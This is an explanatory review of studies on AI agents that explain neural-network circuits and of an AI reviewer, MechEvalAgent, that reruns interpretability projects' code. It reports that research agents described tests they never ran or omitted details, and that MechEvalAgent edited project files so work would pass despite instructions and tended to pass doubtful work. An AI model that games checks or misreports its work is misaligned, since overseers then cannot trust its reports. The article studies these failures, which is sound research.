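One of the 84 models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer, L0_MLP, first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head, L1H2, then averages the marks up to the current position.

Khan and colleagues print HyVE's full work on L0_MLP, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer model. The layer's outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while its outputs for the other letters were within 0.07 of one another. Claude hypothesised that the layer detects "x". Claude tested this by replacing the layer's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and then doing the reverse. The model's answers shifted by 97% of the amount expected from changing the letter itself in one direction, and by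 99% in the other. This is strong evidence, like the California swap in the Dallas example. Claude got both the layer's tag and the overall task right.

L1H2 is harder to describe. One agent correctly wrote that this head collects the marks from earlier positions into a running fraction, but wrongly added that it "attends preferentially to 'x' positions". The head attends equally to every position so far. At the third letter of c, x, a, equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, the correct answer. If the head preferred the "x", giving it 60% of its attention and the other two letters 20% each, the result would be 0.6, which is wrong.

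A common kind of test would have missed the mistake. In one plan for L1H2, the agent would replace the head's output with its average output and check whether the running fraction went wrong. The fraction would go wrong whether the head attended equally or favoured "x", so the test would show that the head matters but not how it works. Khan and colleagues rate the plan as only partly sound for this reason.

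### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Cost for all 84 models | $77 | $148 | $34 | Self-hosted |

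A description earns 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is wrong. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each description independently, and only the lower score counted. The judges' scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 17 parts.

The names alone are enough to score 64% on the tags, so the agents' tag scores are modest, and Qwen's is barely above that baseline. The descriptions are a better measure of whether an agent understood a part.

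Gemini identified the overall task in 83% of cases, but its descriptions scored only 0.59. The gap probably exists because an agent can guess the task from examples, such as c, x, a turning into 0, 1/2, 1/3, without looking inside the model. HyVE's instructions for the summary also give the examples priority when they conflict with the mechanisms. This makes the task description more accurate, but it means a correct description is no evidence that the agent understood the parts.

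HyVE's summary also includes a sentence or two on how information flows from one part to the next. These sentences are the closest thing in the study to a narrative, but nobody scored them. For the "x" model, such a sentence could join a correct account of L0_MLP to the mistaken one of L1H2 and still read well.

### Where the testing breaks down

To find out where HyVE goes wrong, the researchers rated its intermediate steps on 10 tasks with 17 parts in total. With GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini as the writer model, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. With Qwen, 7 did, and the rest often failed because Qwen added details it had no evidence for.

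The tests were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means a plan tests the whole hypothesis, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The two human raters often disagreed about these plans, so the smaller differences between models may not be meaningful.

One agent planned an incomplete test of an MLP layer that flags words such as "offer" and "free" as spam. It hypothesised that the layer detects spam patterns by combining information from earlier words, and planned to interfere with the layer on spam words to see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the layer matters for detecting spam, but it wouldn't support the claim about earlier words. That claim particularly needed a test, because an MLP layer processes one position at a time.

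Only about half of GPT-5.4's attempts ran without an error, so many of its well-designed tests produced no result, and it left more parts unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Common mistakes included mismatched array sizes, misused helper functions and miscounted positions after the start-of-text marker.

Claude had the opposite problem, with reliable code but weaker tests. This may be worse for someone reading the explanation, because a crash leaves a trace in the log, whereas a weak test that runs lets HyVE record the hypothesis as supported. Khan and colleagues also compare only whole writer models. They show that models with fewer unresolved parts tended to explain better, but they don't report how often a supported hypothesis was right.

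Coding errors will probably become rarer with newer models, but the other problems may remain. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, where the agents ran newer models such as Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent came close to the human experts at picking features that respond only to the target concept (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). When the researchers amplified the chosen features, as in the Portuguese example, the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. Part of that gap may be due to the set-up, because the agents could measure activations during the search but had no tool for amplifying a feature. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

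### Skipping the test

Without its testing stage, HyVE named the overall task correctly somewhat less often, and its description scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Most of a description's quality therefore comes from the first guess.

Khan and colleagues stress that even a correct guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as an explanation of a mechanism. Their result shows why the test matters, because if tested and untested descriptions are nearly equal in quality on average, a reader can't easily tell from the text which ones are backed by evidence.

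The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It used the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information as HyVE, but without the fixed sequence of steps. They then checked by hand what it had done:

| What Claude Code did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Intervened on the model | 15 |
| Only observed the model | 12 |
| Inferred the task from the examples without loading the model | 4 |

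Claude Code and HyVE each identified the overall task in about 77% of cases, although HyVE did better on tags and descriptions. So an agent can skip the intervention in more than half of its investigations, and never open the model in some, without lowering its task score.

Claude Code can run interventions, and it did so in 15 cases. HyVE's instructions require at least one for every hypothesis, and that requirement alone, rather than the whole loop, might explain much of the difference. Either way, an agent free to choose its own methods will often write an explanation without testing it causally.

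### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are tiny, and every part on the agent's list does something useful. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, as it completed sums such as "12+30+25=".

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had worked out the broad structure of this circuit by removing as much of the computation as they could. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the internal state at each position with its average over other sums with the same token there, so no position held information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, they let the last position read from the others. After that, they blocked it from doing so. This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. When they delayed the transfer of information by one more layer, performance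 collapsed. Llama therefore seems to move all three numbers to the last position in those two layers and do the arithmetic there.

That account covers layers and positions but not individual heads, so Khan and colleagues worked out the role of each part themselves. They switched parts off and tested Llama on 99 sums it had previously answered correctly. Six of the ten parts mattered.

| Part | Role | Accuracy after switching it off |
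|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | Carries the first number | 19% |
| L15H13 | Carries the second number | 37% |
| L15H3 | Carries the third number | 75% |
| L15H31 | Backup for the third number | 98% alone, 41% with L15H3 also off |
| L16H1 | Second backup for the third number | 12% with L15H3 and L15H31 also off |
| L20_MLP | Contributes to the arithmetic | 74% |

The researchers included the other four as decoys. Their outputs point toward the right answer when read with the logit lens, but Llama's accuracy barely depends on them. For L31_MLP, the last MLP layer, the right answer was among the lens's top five candidates for 57% of the sums, but switching the layer off lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

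Three people rated the descriptions that HyVE wrote with each writer model.

| Writer model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Testing led Claude to revise its explanation of L16H1. The head attends mainly to the third number, so Claude first hypothesised that it was the main route for that number and predicted that switching it off would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't change. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with the other two heads that carry the third number. Accuracy fell sharply, which supported the new hypothesis. Without the first test, Claude would have mistaken L16H1 for the main route, which is normally L15H3.

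Gemini often made the mistake that Claude's test had prevented. It described a part as causing the answer based on where a head attended or on the right answer appearing in the logit lens. At most four of its seven wrong descriptions were of decoys, so at least three were of parts that matter.

This reverses the ranking from the benchmark, where Gemini had the highest scores for both descriptions and tasks. One likely reason is that the benchmark has no decoys. Every listed part matters, so an agent that treats correlation as cause will rarely be wrong about whether a part matters. HyVE's standard instructions may have made this worse, because they state that the listed parts "have been identified as causally relevant". If Khan and colleagues kept that line for Llama, it was misleading about four of the ten parts, though Claude and GPT-5.4 still mostly did well.

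A single circuit with ten parts is too little evidence to conclude that Gemini is generally worse at explaining ordinary models, but it does show that a good score on small, tidy circuits may not carry over to them. Memorisation is unlikely to have caused the difference, since *All for One* came out after all three models' reported training cutoffs.

### Running the code behind 30 projects

Khan and colleagues could inspect every test because they had designed the agent to record each one. Readers of a finished research report usually have to trust that its experiments took place as described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues checked 30 interpretability projects by having an AI reviewer run the projects' code.

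An AI research agent produced 20 of the 30 projects. Ten of these were attempts to replicate published findings, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were published work by human researchers.

The reviewer, MechEvalAgent, is built on Claude Code. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code runs, whether it follows the plan and whether the conclusions match the results. It also tries to repeat each experiment in a fresh session, using the plan and code but not the report. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results. Finally, MechEvalAgent checks whether the finding holds for at least one new example or model.

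More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. These rates are high partly because MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a failure in any one review counted. Code that crashed could also count as a failure, even if the research agent fixed the error in the next step.

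The most common coherence problem was the lack of error bars or statistical tests, which affected all 20 of the agent's projects and 4 of the 10 human ones. This weakens a report but doesn't make it false. It's more worrying that 7 of the 30 projects didn't carry out their plan as written, and that 7 failed to justify important choices or conclusions. The published averages imply that only one project drew a conclusion that contradicted its results.

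That project was a replication of the "Mary and John" circuit. The research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when the agent had tested the circuit in isolation, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favored the wrong one. The agent's instructions had included the published hypothesis, and the agent may also have known the answer beforehand, as Claude did in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

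### When the report and the code disagree

In another project, the research agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for how well its circuit worked. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three reviews. The results differed because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples, which could be seen in the code but wasn't mentioned in the report. The human judge found no problem with the project.

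Here the omission did little harm because it made the circuit look slightly worse than it was. But a reader couldn't have known that from the report, and the same omission could also hide the fact that a result holds only for a few favourable examples.

Some agents' reports describe tests that never took place. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an early account of the project, describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model when their code had not done so. Chenhao Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which the agent's "validation" never ran the model and only checked whether a part was on the list of parts the agent had received. An agent could truthfully write that every part in its narrative had passed this check.

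When an agent invents or omits a test, readers have no real result to compare with its claims. By contrast, readers could check the misleading labels in *ADAG* against the effects of interventions that researchers had run.

Human researchers also leave gaps in the code they publish. One published project on removing concepts from language models reported how well the method withstood attacks, but its public code didn't include the attacks. The researchers may well have run those experiments, but nobody else can repeat them from that code.

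### What the human judges missed

The human judges found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others that the judges had missed. In one project, on how a model handles unanswerable questions, the judge wrote only that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent reported that switching off the circuit the agent had identified had 0.73 times the effect of switching off random parts, which undermines the claim that the circuit matters.

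Some of the 51 extra problems are less important than that. MechEvalAgent and the judges disagreed most about whether code was redundant, agreeing in only 30% to 40% of projects. MechEvalAgent tended to object when an agent had copied a block of code to use on new inputs, and the judges didn't. Redundant code could account for a large share of the extra problems, and it doesn't affect whether an explanation is true. The count is also uncertain, because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 extra problems rather than 51.

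The 20 problems that only people found include a serious one from a project on multilingual instructions. The agent reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, but the score came from translation alone.

The judges were three of the paper's authors, who had good reason to want the system to work. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5. Independent judges would make the results more convincing. Each project had only one judge, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed. The examples that readers can check against the code, such as the 20 acronyms, don't depend on the judges' opinions.

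### Reviewing the text alone

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted reviewers, one that could read only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human judges fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

The restricted reviewers, which saw only the polished report, were too harsh and failed many items that the judges had passed. The checklist offered only "pass" and "fail", so a reviewer that couldn't check something had no way to say so. Their 45% agreement with the judges was below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

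The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of running code. Some checklist items are about whether the code works, and the judges had run it. The restricted reviewers might have given fewer wrong answers if they had been offered "cannot tell" as a third option, though they still couldn't have found the missing examples in the acronym project by reading the report.

Running the code takes time, which is one reason reviewers seldom do it. The judges spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for the research agent's projects and about an hour for those by humans.

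It also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. They also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work. Requiring a project to pass all three reviews partly guards against this.
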